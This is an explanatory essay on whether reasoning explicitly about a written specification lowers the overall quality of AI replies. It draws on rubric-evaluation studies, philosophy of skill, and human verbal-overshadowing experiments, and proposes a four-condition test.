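# Does reasoning explicitly about rules make AI outputs worse?

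## What it means to deliberate over a specification, and how whole outputs are judged

Companies that build AI assistants write down how they want the assistants to behave, and some train their models to reason about those rules in words before answering. They do this because a model that works through the rules should break fewer of them. But the reasoning may also make answers stiff or unnatural, and people who judge them as a whole may like them less, even when the answers follow every rule.

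A request from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document that sets out intended behaviour for the models behind ChatGPT, shows what that could look like. Someone writes that their father died last year, that they are still having a hard time, and that their friends seem tired of hearing about it. OpenAI wants a reply that understands the person's emotional state and offers some ways forward. Elsewhere in the document it rules out pretended feelings, lecturing and "therapy speak". Suppose the assistant sends this (invented) reply:

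> I'm sorry for your loss. Grief has no fixed timeline, and it's normal to still be thinking about your father. It can feel isolating when friends seem less available. You could consider a support group, a counsellor or a journal. If it would help to say more about him, you're welcome to.

The reply would pass a checklist, since it offers condolence, reassurance, suggestions and an invitation to go on, and doesn't lecture. But it would suit anyone whose father had died, and it shows no interest in this particular father. A friend might have skipped the suggestions and asked what he was like. The reply may be therapy speak, but even deciding that requires judging it as a whole. The answer that OpenAI marks as compliant is longer and kinder, with ideas such as planting a tree in the father's memory, but it has much the same parts in much the same order.

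Readers seem to like formulaic sympathy when they read one reply at a time and have no chance to tire of the formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support and had raters label what each phrase was doing. One sequence, roughly paraphrase and validate, then advise and inform, then encourage, matched 83 to 90% of the replies from three language models and 40% of the replies from human writers. A separate group of people found the models' replies more empathic, with average ratings of about 4.2 against 3.7. The three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) answer directly, without reasoning first, so formulaic sympathy can evidently arise without deliberation over rules.

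### Models, reasoning and rules

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely every possible token is to come next and picks one. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then on conversations so that it answers as an assistant would. They usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely.

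A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model generates both in the same way, but the answer then depends on the chain of thought as well as on the request. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Users rarely see all of it; OpenAI shows them a summary at most. Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that switches the chain of thought on or off. ChatGPT has let some users choose between lighter and more extended thinking since September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

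A specification is a written statement of how a model should behave. It can be a long public document like the Model Spec or a page of instructions for a single application. In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 103 rules for five applications, including children's stories and travel planning. They divided these into safety rules, which state what a reply must not contain, and behavioural rules, which cover everything else, such as content, aims and format. Specifications also cover subjective traits, and *SpecEval* (2025) gives expressing empathy as an example. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, relies more on judgement than on rules and warns against a rigid habit of always recommending professional help when emotions come up.

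Explicit deliberation, in what follows, means reasoning written out before the answer about what a specification requires.

### Three ways for rules to reach an answer

People who say that rules make a model stiff may have any of three things in mind.

Rules can influence a model's output in three ways. A developer can put them in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the request, and the model may then answer without reasoning about them first. The model can also reason explicitly about rules, whether they are in the prompt or recalled from training. For example, it might write "the user is grieving, the guidelines rule out therapy speak, so acknowledge the loss and keep it plain" before it starts the reply. Finally, developers can train the model on rewards derived from rules. A model trained this way may have no rules in its prompt and write no chain of thought, yet still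 produce condolence, reassurance, suggestions and invitation in that order, because replies of that shape earned high rewards.

Real systems mix these. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method in which developers put the safety policy in the prompt only while generating training examples. The model then learns to recall the policy in its chain of thought, and a scoring model that can read the policy supplies the rewards. If the resulting assistant sounds stiff, we can't tell why from its sound alone, and the remedy depends on the cause. Switching off thinking mode would fix stiffness that comes from deliberation, but not stiffness that comes from training habits or an overlong prompt.

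### Judging the whole

Holistic quality is how good an output is when someone judges it as a whole, including its tone, naturalness and fit to the occasion. Developers know it is hard to specify and measure. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not expect everything important about a model's behaviour to reduce to explicit rules, and that tone and style are hard to convey in prose. Its March 2026 release notes describe tone, relevance and conversational flow as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks".

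The most direct way to judge whole outputs is a blind paired comparison. A rater reads two replies to the same request, without knowing where either came from, and says which is better. The result is a win rate. Blinding is essential because earlier experiments reviewed by Gueorguieva and colleagues found that people rate the same reply as less empathic when told that an AI wrote it. In a test of reasoning, raters must also not see the chain of thought, because it would show which condition produced the reply.

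An overall rating is instead a single number. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reproduces an official scale for school essays, on which a rater gives each essay one mark from 1 (very little or no mastery) to 6 (clear and consistent mastery). The paper then turns this scale into a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, with four traits and 20 checklist items. A rubric score is the sum of the marks on such a list.

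A rubric score is usually a weighted sum, S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where each s is the mark on one criterion and each w is its weight. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, object that such a sum leaves out how qualities affect one another, whatever the weights. In the example of the grieving user, a list of support services improves a reply from a clinic and spoils a short note from a friend, yet it adds the same amount to both scores. Zou and Xu also draw on Messick's 1994 work on testing to argue that a piece of writing can be good in a way the rubric doesn't list, because whoever writes the rubric fixes the criteria in advance. Their subject is fiction, and their practical evidence is mostly that their own elaborate annotation scheme failed, but the limitation of a weighted sum applies to condolence notes too. Adding a criterion for whether the parts fit together would solve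 the problem, but a rater can score that criterion only by judging the whole.

There is also a serious case for rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, faults single overall scores for giving no reasons and for letting judges drift towards superficial cues. A rubric is more useful than a 4 out of 6 for finding out what went wrong in a reply. It can also give very consistent results, but *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that judges can agree with one another without the score being valid. A poor rubric can even make good judges less accurate. In a small study for *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose between paired answers on 100 items. They reached 92.0% accuracy with human-written rubrics but struggled with model-generated ones. Raters who are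 meant to judge the whole output should therefore not be given a rubric.

Constraint satisfaction, the share of stated requirements that an output meets, is the measure furthest from holistic quality. Zhang and colleagues base their benchmark, SpecBench, on it. A reply that breaks any safety rule scores 0. A safe reply scores 0.3 + 0.7r, where r is the share of applicable behavioural rules that it meets. A safe reply that meets eight out of ten rules therefore scores 0.86, whether it sounds warm or impersonal. Some rules concern quality, such as the requirement that children's stories be engaging, but SpecBench counts each rule only as met or unmet.

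The marks in SpecBench come from an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of human raters. Two results show why human ratings are preferable here. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, asked a model a narrow question, whether a passage contained an explicit step of inference, and its answers agreed with those of five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how thinking makes models read "some" and "or" more literally, model raters sorted free-form answers. The best rater's agreement with human labels was only 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the study used forced choices instead. Judging whether a condolence note sounds natural is surely closer to sorting free-form answers than to identifying a step of inference.

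### The claim as an experiment

This makes the claim falsifiable. In the test, one model answers the same requests under four conditions, and human raters judge each reply as a whole without knowing which condition produced it.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| **No specification in the prompt** | A: the model answers directly | B: the model thinks about the request, then answers |
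| **Specification in the prompt** | C: the model reads the rules and answers directly | D: the model reasons about what the rules require, then answers |

Let each letter stand for the average rating in its cell. Reasoning costs A − B when there are no rules in the prompt, and C − D when there are. The claimed harm is the difference between those costs, which statisticians call an interaction:

extra loss = (C − D) − (A − B)

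Made-up ratings on a seven-point scale show why the subtraction is needed. Suppose A is 5.0, B is 4.8, C is 4.7 and D is 3.9. Reasoning then lowers the rating by 0.2 points without rules (A to B) and by 0.8 with them (C to D), so the extra loss is 0.6 and the claim holds. If D were 4.5 instead, replies that come from reasoning about rules would still be the worst of the four, but reasoning would lower the rating by 0.2 points either way, and the claim would fail. Rules and reasoning would each lower the rating, but reasoning *about the rules* would add no further loss. With paired comparisons, raters choose between A and B replies and between C and D replies, and the claim holds if the reasoned reply loses more often in the second comparison.

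*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) used a design like this. It tested one Gemma model in four conditions, with thinking on or off and with or without a fixed set of worked examples in the prompt, and compared thinking with non-thinking separately for each kind of prompt. The model was acting as a judge and the prompts added examples, not rules, so the result doesn't bear directly on stiffness.

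Most of the relevant evidence fills only part of the table. Experiments that switch reasoning on and off for writing, conversation or role-play usually supply A and B. Studies of models that reason over policies supply C and D, but they tend to measure how many rules the output follows, and deliberation often improves that measure. When Zhang and colleagues made the model Qwen3-14B reason in stages about the behavioural rules, then the safety rules, then the whole list, its SpecBench score rose from 51.03% to 62.92%. This result is compatible with the claim that reasoning about rules makes outputs worse as a whole. Training a model against explicit criteria changes the model itself, so it can shift all four cells at once. Complaints about deployed assistants mostly concern something like D, with no other cell for comparison. Experiments on people fill none of the cells but offer an analogy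 in verbal overshadowing, the finding that describing something in words can impair later recognition of it.

Even the conditions that researchers have tested may not match their labels, especially "reasoning off". Lei and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode disabled, still wrote out explicit inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Strictly telling models to give only the answer worked better, but it also cut accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points across five models. The questions had right answers, and models may be less likely to write out reasoning when asked for something like a condolence note. Still, where reasoning leaks into the "off" condition, both differences shrink and a real harm becomes harder to detect. Switching thinking on can also involve other changes. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), which tests how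 models handle conflicting instructions, notes that its models ran with different sampling settings (which control how randomly the program picks each token) when thinking was on, so each comparison is between two configurations and doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

A model that has memorized a policy in training can recall it even in cell B, where the prompt contains no rules. Some of the harm that should appear only in D then also appears in B, and the experiment underestimates the extra loss. An experimenter could avoid this by using a model without such training, or could read the chains of thought and separate the replies in which the rules came up from the rest.

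## Why reasoning about rules might spoil an output, and why it might not

Philosophers argued over whether skilled people follow rules long before anyone could switch a language model's reasoning on and off. Their examples are cooks, pilots and people telling jokes, so their arguments can't settle what happens in a model. Most of the reasons for expecting explicit deliberation to do harm come from this debate, though some of its best-known arguments don't show that it does.

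### Skill and the rules for it

In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that doing something intelligently means first considering a rule for how to do it and then following that rule. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. Ryle's main objection is that this leads to an infinite regress. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. If doing anything well required considering a rule first, then considering that rule well would require considering another one, and nobody could ever begin.

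Two steps in the regress matter for a model with a specification. The model has to pick the relevant rule, and it has to work out how that rule applies to the case, because rules are general. A model that recalls a rule against therapy speak must still judge whether "grief has no fixed timeline" is therapy speak. The developer could add a definition, but then the model would have to apply the definition. Ryle also pointed out that some skills have no stated rules. A witty person can't say how he constructs his jokes, and Ryle thought the same was true of tact.

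Ryle's regress argument shows that rules are never enough for good performance. If a model has a poor sense of tone, the argument gives us reason to doubt that reasoning about a rule on tone will help. But it doesn't show that considering rules makes performance worse. Ryle accepted that people often reflect in order to act properly, and he counted a readiness to detect and correct lapses as part of skill.

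Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, does argue that attending to the elements of a skill makes people perform it worse. He distinguished attending to a thing from relying on it while attending to something else. A batsman relies on his bat while he watches the ball, and if he looks at the bat he misses. Polanyi thought nobody can do both with the same thing at once, so people who attend to the elements of a skill perform it less smoothly, and complete attention to them would paralyse the performance. He added that people can't describe much of what they rely on. For example, they recognise a familiar face at a glance, but any description they give of it would fit millions of others.

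On this view, a model that reasons about condolence, reassurance and suggestions as separate requirements may write a reply in which they still feel separate. But Polanyi also thought that taking a whole apart deepens our understanding of it, provided we then put it back together. The batsman has no time to do that, but a model's chain of thought comes before its answer, so it could analyse first and reassemble the parts as it writes.

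Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1980), in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, make the effect of rules depend on how skilled the performer already is. The brothers, an operations researcher and a philosopher at Berkeley, wrote the report with US Air Force funding and took many examples from flying:

- A novice applies rules to features that anyone can recognise, such as an instrument reading.
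- A competent pilot recognises patterns that take experience to see, such as being too high on the approach, and follows guidelines for correcting them.
- A proficient pilot sees the whole situation in the light of a goal, and so knows which patterns matter, but still chooses an action by a memorized maxim.
- An expert no longer needs the maxim, because the situation itself brings the right response to mind.
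- In moments of mastery, the expert also stops monitoring the performance and becomes absorbed in it.

Expert pilots reportedly fly worse when they suddenly reflect on what they are doing. If the same holds for models, rules should help a model that writes poorly and hinder one that writes well.

The brothers relied on interviews with pilots, training manuals and published accounts of people learning chess and jazz. Their report includes no experiment that made experts reflect and measured the result. It does cite one in which 24 people had to check whether a rule held. When the rule was about stamps on sealed envelopes, 22 of them chose correctly, compared with seven when it linked arbitrary symbols. This is a good argument for writing specifications with familiar worked examples. But people were reasoning about a rule in both conditions, so the result is little evidence of whether deliberation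 does harm.

### Experts who think while they perform

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view that Ryle had attacked, or a close relative of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, their 2001 position is that knowing how to swim is knowing the fact that a certain way of swimming is a way you could swim. The obvious objection is that a beginner can watch a swimmer, learn that this is a way to swim, and still sink. Stanley and Williamson reply that the swimmer must grasp the fact in a distinctively practical way. Critics find this obscure, or suspect that this practical grasp is just know-how renamed. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it clearer by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already execute. By that standard, the instruction "be warm without gushing" isn't a program for anyone who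 can't already do it.

They answer the regress by denying that a person has to consider a piece of knowledge in order to use it. In an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet, someone leaving a room acts on the knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, without putting it into words. Some scholars think this is all that Ryle meant to prove. So both sides can agree that skilled people needn't recite rules. They disagree about what know-how consists of, but that dispute doesn't settle whether reciting rules does damage. A model may likewise have learned a rule so thoroughly that writing it out changes nothing.

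In *Thought in Action* (2016), Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former professional ballet dancer, disputes the claim that thinking damages performance. She argues that conscious thought usually accompanies expert performance at its best. Her argument covers people such as professional athletes, performing artists, chess masters and writers, but not everyday skills like driving. In Marshall's interview with her, *thought in action panpsychism and not using the f word*, she suggests that people may have cause and effect reversed, and that performers stop and think because the performance is already going badly. She also responds to a well-known study in which giving reasons made students worse at ranking jams, saying that the students had no training in how to think about jam.

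To test the idea that fast experts don't deliberate, Montero asked four strong chess players to think aloud during games that allowed each player one minute in total. The players expected talking to slow them down too much, but they talked almost without stopping, beat slightly weaker opponents, lost to slightly stronger ones and felt that they had played as well as usual. Montero concedes that talking may have slowed them a little and that her experiment was too coarse to tell. It also had no silent games for comparison. The result makes it implausible that deliberation paralyses experts, but the claim about language models concerns a modest loss of quality, which a test of four players could easily miss.

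What the players talked about may matter more than the fact that they talked. Montero reports in *How Fast Can You Think?* that one of them was working through moves and trying to avoid an opening he disliked. He was thinking about the game, whereas Polanyi warns against attending to the elements of one's own technique, so Montero and Polanyi could both be right. Similarly, a model might write a better reply to a grieving person after reasoning about that person, but a worse one after reasoning about the rules for such replies.

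Writing also differs from flying or batting because a writer can revise. Montero told Marshall that good writers are typically good revisers, whereas good speakers get it right the first time. A model without a chain of thought is like a speaker, because it can't take back a word it has produced. A chain of thought lets it write drafts and discard them before it answers.

### Five ways deliberation could do harm

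For a language model, these arguments become hypotheses about what happens between the request and the answer. Five seem worth testing.

One possible explanation is that reasoning gives too much weight to qualities that are easy to name. Suppose, for illustration, that readers give accuracy, completeness and compliance with policy a weight of 0.2 each, and tone a weight of 0.4. A model is choosing between draft A, which is thorough and cold, and draft B, which is a little less thorough and much warmer. While it deliberates, the model has plenty to write about the first three qualities and little about tone, so the weights behind its choice shift to 0.3 for each of those three and 0.1 for tone.

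| Illustrative scores | Each nameable attribute | Tone | Total with readers' weights | Total with shifted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Draft B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

With the readers' weights, A scores 3 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 and B scores 3 × 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74, so B should win. With the shifted weights, A wins by 0.84 to 0.71. The model can choose A even if it still gives tone some weight. If the other three weights stay equal, A wins once the weight on tone falls below about 0.29. A rubric with the shifted weights would also record the worse choice as an improvement. If this is how deliberation does harm, reasoning about rules should raise marks on the attributes the rules name and lower marks on tone. A finding that marks on tone hold steady or improve would count against this explanation.

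Reasoning can change what a model's choices depend on. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models chose between options, with or without an instruction to explain their reasoning first. Explaining changed how strongly an option's position swayed them. The estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1, and in Qwen 3 it switched direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), by contrast, a smaller Qwen 3 model compared answers, and its thinking mode made it less sensitive to both order and length. When the experimenters padded the worse answer, the model's consistency was 83.5 with thinking and 73.9 without. Those comparisons had verifiable right answers, whereas the economic choices depended partly on appetite for risk, which may explain the difference. A condolence note is more like the economic choices in that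 respect. But a model wouldn't name an option's position as a reason for choosing it, so neither result tests the weighting hypothesis.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) has a more suitable design. Models from four families, each tested with and without thinking, choose an option and name the attribute that mattered most. In a fresh conversation, they score how decisive each of four attributes is. An experimenter could make tone one of the attributes, estimate its real weight from the choices, and test whether thinking lowers that weight.

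Polanyi's faces suggest another kind of loss, in which detail disappears because words don't capture it. Suppose the chain of thought restates the grieving user's message as "user is bereaved and feels isolated". This leaves out the friends who seem tired of listening, and with them a hint about what the person wants. The original message is still in the model's input, so the detail is lost only if the answer depends more on the summary than on the message. Readers could test this by trying to match replies to the messages from bereaved people that prompted them. If detail is being lost, they should find replies written with reasoning harder to match than those written without it.

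Checking for compliance may also distract a model from the purpose of the request. Ryle observed that a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls it intelligent, because intelligence means applying criteria and not merely satisfying them. A model could likewise use its chain of thought to check a draft against each rule and stop when every rule is satisfied, without considering whether a reply meant to comfort someone would do so. If this happens, adding rules that the draft already satisfies should make the reasoned answer worse, because more of the reasoning would go to checks that change nothing. Explaining the purpose of each rule should make the answer better. If neither change affects ratings, this kind of distraction isn't the problem.

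The vocabulary and manner of the reasoning may also leak into the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, has labelling rules for an obvious form of this. Under those rules, an answer leaks if it narrates the model's own process, wavers or corrects itself, as in "It seems to face left—no, looking again, it should face right". A polished explanation with headings and numbered steps doesn't count. This definition would miss stiffness, such as a condolence note with headings and numbered steps. A better test would measure how much wording the reply shares with the specification and the chain of thought, then have someone rewrite the reply in ordinary language without changing its content. If leakage caused the lower rating, the rewrite should recover most of the loss.

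Models can learn, at least in part, to keep the style of their reasoning separate from the style of their answers. In *Native Reasoning Models* (2026), a trained model used words such as "premise" and "explanation" more in its reasoning, and kept the formatting that marks a final answer in mathematics out of it. This shows that features of the answer stayed out of the reasoning, but for reasoning to make an answer stiff, features of the reasoning would have to carry over into the answer.

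Finally, reasoning may push answers towards a template. A plan to acknowledge, reassure and then suggest would suit most sad messages, and a model that plans every time may keep arriving at it. Its answers should then be more alike with reasoning on, both between different people and across repeated answers to one person. The evidence for this is weak so far. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suppressed the chain of thought in three reasoning models and found that their answers were generally no more varied in meaning, except for a small gain in stories (0.046 on the study's measure of diversity). Sibling models trained to answer directly had become about as repetitive, so most of the sameness came from training. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, found no systematic relationship between training for reasoning and the variety of a model's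 ideas.

There is one hint that the words of the reasoning do matter. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), models gave more varied answers when they reasoned in languages other than English, and the variety increased with a language's distance from English in the models' internal representations. So reasoning in English may narrow the answers somewhat. None of these studies involved reasoning about a specification, though, and a specification might supply its own template.

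Only overweighting and displaced purpose depend on rules. Rules name the attributes that gain too much weight, and compliance can displace an answer's purpose only if there is something to comply with. Any reasoning could cause lost detail, leaking register and templates, so these would lower the ratings of reasoned answers with or without a specification. The claim is that reasoning lowers ratings more when there is a specification. These three problems would add to that extra loss only if the specification made them worse, for example by adding official vocabulary that could leak into the answer.

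### What deliberation could add

The first argument for deliberation is that it lets a model plan. A model that answers directly has to write its opening before it has worked out where the answer is going, which matters much more in a long summary than in a short note. When *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* suppressed the chain of thought, quality fell by 48% on news summaries and from 4.6 to 1.4 on a benchmark of complex requests, but by only 4% on story prompts. Some of the larger losses may come from forcing models to answer in a way they weren't trained to. Still, the pattern fits the planning explanation, which predicts that reasoning helps more as an answer gets longer and its parts depend more on one another. If reasoning helped short condolence notes as much as long summaries, planning would not explain the gain.

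Reasoning could also catch errors before the reader sees them. For example, a model might write "grief has no fixed timeline" in its chain of thought, use a rule against therapy speak to identify the phrase as a problem, and replace it. To test whether such revision helps, human raters could compare the first draft in a chain of thought with the final reply. They should prefer the final reply if revision improves the output, and the draft if revision makes it worse.

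Current models may seldom revise in this way when they write. *R2-Write* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the steps in the reasoning of Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Checking answers and backtracking from mistakes were important on mathematics problems but largely absent on writing tasks, where the models mostly set subgoals. The paper suggests this is one reason reasoning had brought only modest gains in writing. So if an experiment with such models found no benefit from reasoning about rules, that might be weak evidence about models that do revise.

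A slower answer may also meet a need that a fast one misses. Montero describes a nurse who had three minutes to prepare for a pregnant woman with gunshot wounds and who requested ultrasound and the labour and delivery team as well as the usual trauma staff. Montero presents this as quick conscious thought, while a commenter on her post thought the nurse was simply recalling a protocol. Either reading is encouraging for a specification, since a protocol is a set of rules, in this case one that would have brought in the right people. The grieving user's remark about tired friends may mean that the user wants to talk and has nobody left to talk to. A rule to look for such needs could prompt the model to ask about the father instead of recommending a support group. The benefit should then be largest for messages with an unstated need and close to zero for those without one. An equal benefit for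 both would suggest that the model was not detecting unstated needs.

### Longer and better-trained reasoning

The two sides disagree most clearly about what happens as reasoning gets longer. If reasoning shifts weights, buries the original message and spreads official language, ratings should fall as it gets longer. If it helps the model plan and fix its output, ratings should rise and then level off once nothing is left to fix. Ratings that rise and then fall would mean that models overthink past some length. Each side would then be right about different lengths, and the effect in practice would depend on how long the models people use reason for. An experimenter has to set the length of reasoning and keep the requests the same, because models tend to reason for longer about harder requests. Otherwise, comparing long and short reasoning would make reasoning look worse than it is.

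The Dreyfus brothers and Montero make opposite predictions about the effect of training. If the Dreyfus brothers are right, the better a model writes unaided, the more its writing suffers when it stops to consult rules. If Montero is right, a bad result from deliberation suggests that the model hasn't been trained to deliberate well, and the harm should shrink as models learn to reason about tone as well as they reason about mathematics.

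*Multi-Crit* (2025) tested models that judge images and text against several criteria. Thinking improved smaller models' judgements on every measure, but it helped larger models little and may have amplified their biases. This resembles the brothers' pattern, although losing a benefit isn't the same as being harmed. Some models trained by reinforcement learning on narrow data also became worse at recognising trade-offs, where one answer is better on one criterion and worse on another, as with the cold and warm drafts.

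More training could therefore help or hurt, depending on what the developers reward. If they reward answers that people prefer as a whole, a chain of thought that spoils the answer gets less reward, and all five harms should diminish. If they reward a rubric that leaves out tone, the model should learn to choose the cold draft more reliably as its rubric score rises.

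## Human experiments on describing what one has seen or tasted

Polanyi thought people are bad at describing faces. Psychologists have tested whether trying to describe a face makes it harder to recognise. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery and then gave them an unrelated task for 20 minutes. Next, half wrote a description of the robber, while the other half listed US states and their capitals. After that, everyone looked at a line-up of eight faces that included the robber, and could pick him out or answer that he wasn't there.

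Of the 44 people who had described the robber, 17 (39%) picked him out, compared with 28 (64%) of the 44 who had listed capitals. This loss of 25 percentage points was striking because going over something in words normally helps people remember it. Further experiments in the same paper suggested that putting the memory into words caused the loss. Melcher and Schooler (1996) report in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* that, in these experiments, describing a colour also impaired memory for it, whereas picturing the robber's face without describing it did no harm. Describing a spoken statement, which is already in words, slightly improved memory for it.

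### How large the effect is

Other researchers repeated the experiment with different faces, delays and instructions. Their results varied widely, and some found no effect or even a benefit. Meissner and Brigham pooled these studies in a 2001 meta-analysis and found a small but statistically significant impairment. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) gives its size as 0.12 on a scale much like a correlation coefficient, where 0 means no effect. A later re-analysis of the same data put the impairment at about 12 percentage points, roughly half of what the 1990 study had found.

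Even that may have been too high. Gregory Francis argued in 2012 that the published studies included more significant results than such small samples should have produced, which suggests that studies with null results went unpublished. Schooler himself had noted that the effect seemed to be shrinking over the years.

Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, settled much of this with a common procedure that each laboratory registered in advance. Schooler supplied the original video and line-up and helped write the procedure. One group was told to describe all of the robber's facial features and keep writing for five minutes, while the control group listed countries and their capitals. Thirty-one laboratories took part, and most tested 50 or more people in each condition.

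The organisers mistakenly put the description straight after the video and the 20-minute filler task, a crossword, between the description and the line-up. They had meant to copy Schooler and Engstler-Schooler's Study 1, in which the filler came first, though Study 4 had used an order similar to theirs. One of the laboratories noticed the mistake, and before anyone had analysed the results, the organisers decided to run a second round in the intended order. 22 laboratories completed it.

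| | Description straight after the video, then a delay | Delay first, then description just before the line-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original study: correct after describing | 49% (18 of 37) | 39% (17 of 44) |
| Original study: correct without describing | 71% (27 of 38) | 64% (28 of 44) |
| Original difference | −22 points | −25 points |
| Difference across replicating laboratories | −4.0 points | −16.3 points |
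| 95% confidence interval | −7.2 to −0.9 | −20.5 to −12.1 |

(The delay in the original Study 4 was ten minutes, not 20.)

When people described the robber just before the line-up, the effect was large. Describers did worse in all 22 laboratories, by 1 to 29 points, and the results varied no more than chance would produce. With the other order, the loss was so small that every laboratory's confidence interval included zero. Counting how many laboratories found a significant effect would therefore have suggested that there was none. An experiment on language models with 50 raters per condition could miss a four-point loss just as easily.

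Changing the order of the tasks changed two delays at once. People in the second round described the robber 20 minutes after seeing him instead of immediately, and they saw the line-up immediately after describing him instead of 20 minutes later. Alogna and colleagues couldn't tell which change mattered. The answer matters to the police because the harm will affect few real witnesses if it depends on going straight from the description to the line-up, but might affect most of them if it depends on waiting before giving a description. An earlier experiment by Finger and Pezdek suggests that the delay before the line-up is what matters, since the effect was weaker when people waited between describing and recognising.

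### When vocabulary falls short of perception

Melcher and Schooler suspected that describing something does harm when people perceive more than they can put into words. To test this, they recruited 107 adults in three groups: 39 novices who drank red wine less than once a month, 43 regular drinkers with little or no training, and 25 experts, mostly wine professionals. The regular drinkers had red wine about seven times a month and the experts about ten, but on a short wine quiz scored out of four, the regular drinkers averaged 1.9 and the experts 3.8.

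Each person tasted a red wine and then spent four minutes either describing it or doing a crossword. They then tasted four wines, including the original, and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the original. Their score was their rating of the original minus their average rating of the other three.

Describing the wine lowered the scores of the regular drinkers only. It made almost no difference to the experts, and the novices did slightly better, though not significantly. Among people who did the crossword, those who drank red wine more often scored higher (a correlation of 0.40). Drinking frequency didn't predict the scores of people who described the wine, but their quiz results did (0.39). This is what we'd expect if describing leads people to rely on what they can say about wine rather than what they can taste.

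The Dreyfus brothers would have expected experts to lose the most by putting their skill into words. These experts apparently lost nothing, because they had words that matched what they tasted. But each condition had only about a dozen experts, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss. The three groups also differed in more than vocabulary. In a 2004 experiment summarised by Chin and Schooler, Melcher and Schooler addressed that problem by training people to recognise mushrooms. Describing a mushroom impaired recognition after training by eye and tended to improve it after training in concepts that people could put into words.

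The relevant comparison for a language model is between how well it writes and how well it can describe good writing. Models have plenty of vocabulary for tone, which would put them closer to the wine experts than to the regular drinkers, but only if they use it accurately. The experts' words evidently tracked differences they could taste, whereas a model might write "warm but not gushing" in its chain of thought and apply the phrase equally to a good draft and a poor one.

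The harm to the regular wine drinkers appeared only on the first of two trials. On the second, their scores rose by 2.8 points on a scale with a maximum of 6. Similar recoveries have occurred with faces and music. Melcher and Schooler suggest that people learn to switch between the taste and the description. The effect also depended on familiarity in *Dissociating Positive and Negative Influences of Verbal Processing*, a 2012 study of picture recognition, where describing something after seeing it interfered with recognising unfamiliar faces and objects but not familiar ones.

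### Thinking aloud about puzzles

Solving a problem is a little more like writing a reply than picking a face from a line-up is. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, studied insight problems, which most people can solve, but usually only after getting stuck and then suddenly seeing the problem differently. In one example, a father dies in a car crash and the doctor who receives his injured son cries, "This child is my son!" The solution is that the doctor is the boy's mother.

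In the first of four experiments, some people stopped partway through solving problems to put their strategies into words, while others spent the break on something unrelated. Those who had explained their strategies then solved fewer problems. The second experiment replicated this result and ruled out the possibility that the break itself had helped the control group. In the third, people talked while they worked, without having to explain or justify anything. Talking reduced their success on insight problems but had no effect on other problems. The harm persisted in the fourth experiment even when the experimenters encouraged people to consider alternative approaches. Schooler and colleagues concluded that talking disrupts processes that people can't report, such as the gradual activation of a memory that eventually supplies the answer.

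Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty point out in *Verbalization and problem solving* that the experiments in which people talked while solving problems confounded insight with spatial thinking. At least two of the three insight problems were largely spatial, such as rearranging a triangle of coins, while the non-insight problems were mostly verbal. Talking might therefore interfere with spatial thinking and have no special effect on insight.

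To separate the two, they gave 80 students 32 problems, eight each of spatial insight, spatial non-insight, verbal insight and verbal non-insight. Half the students worked in silence and half thought aloud, after practising on both kinds of problem. Those who thought aloud had a lower success rate on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but on only three of the 16 verbal ones. Whether a problem required insight made no difference. The effects were small and few were significant for individual problems, but overall, thinking aloud affected spatial and verbal problems differently. Weisberg and a colleague had also found no harm from thinking aloud on a well-known insight problem about mounting a candle.

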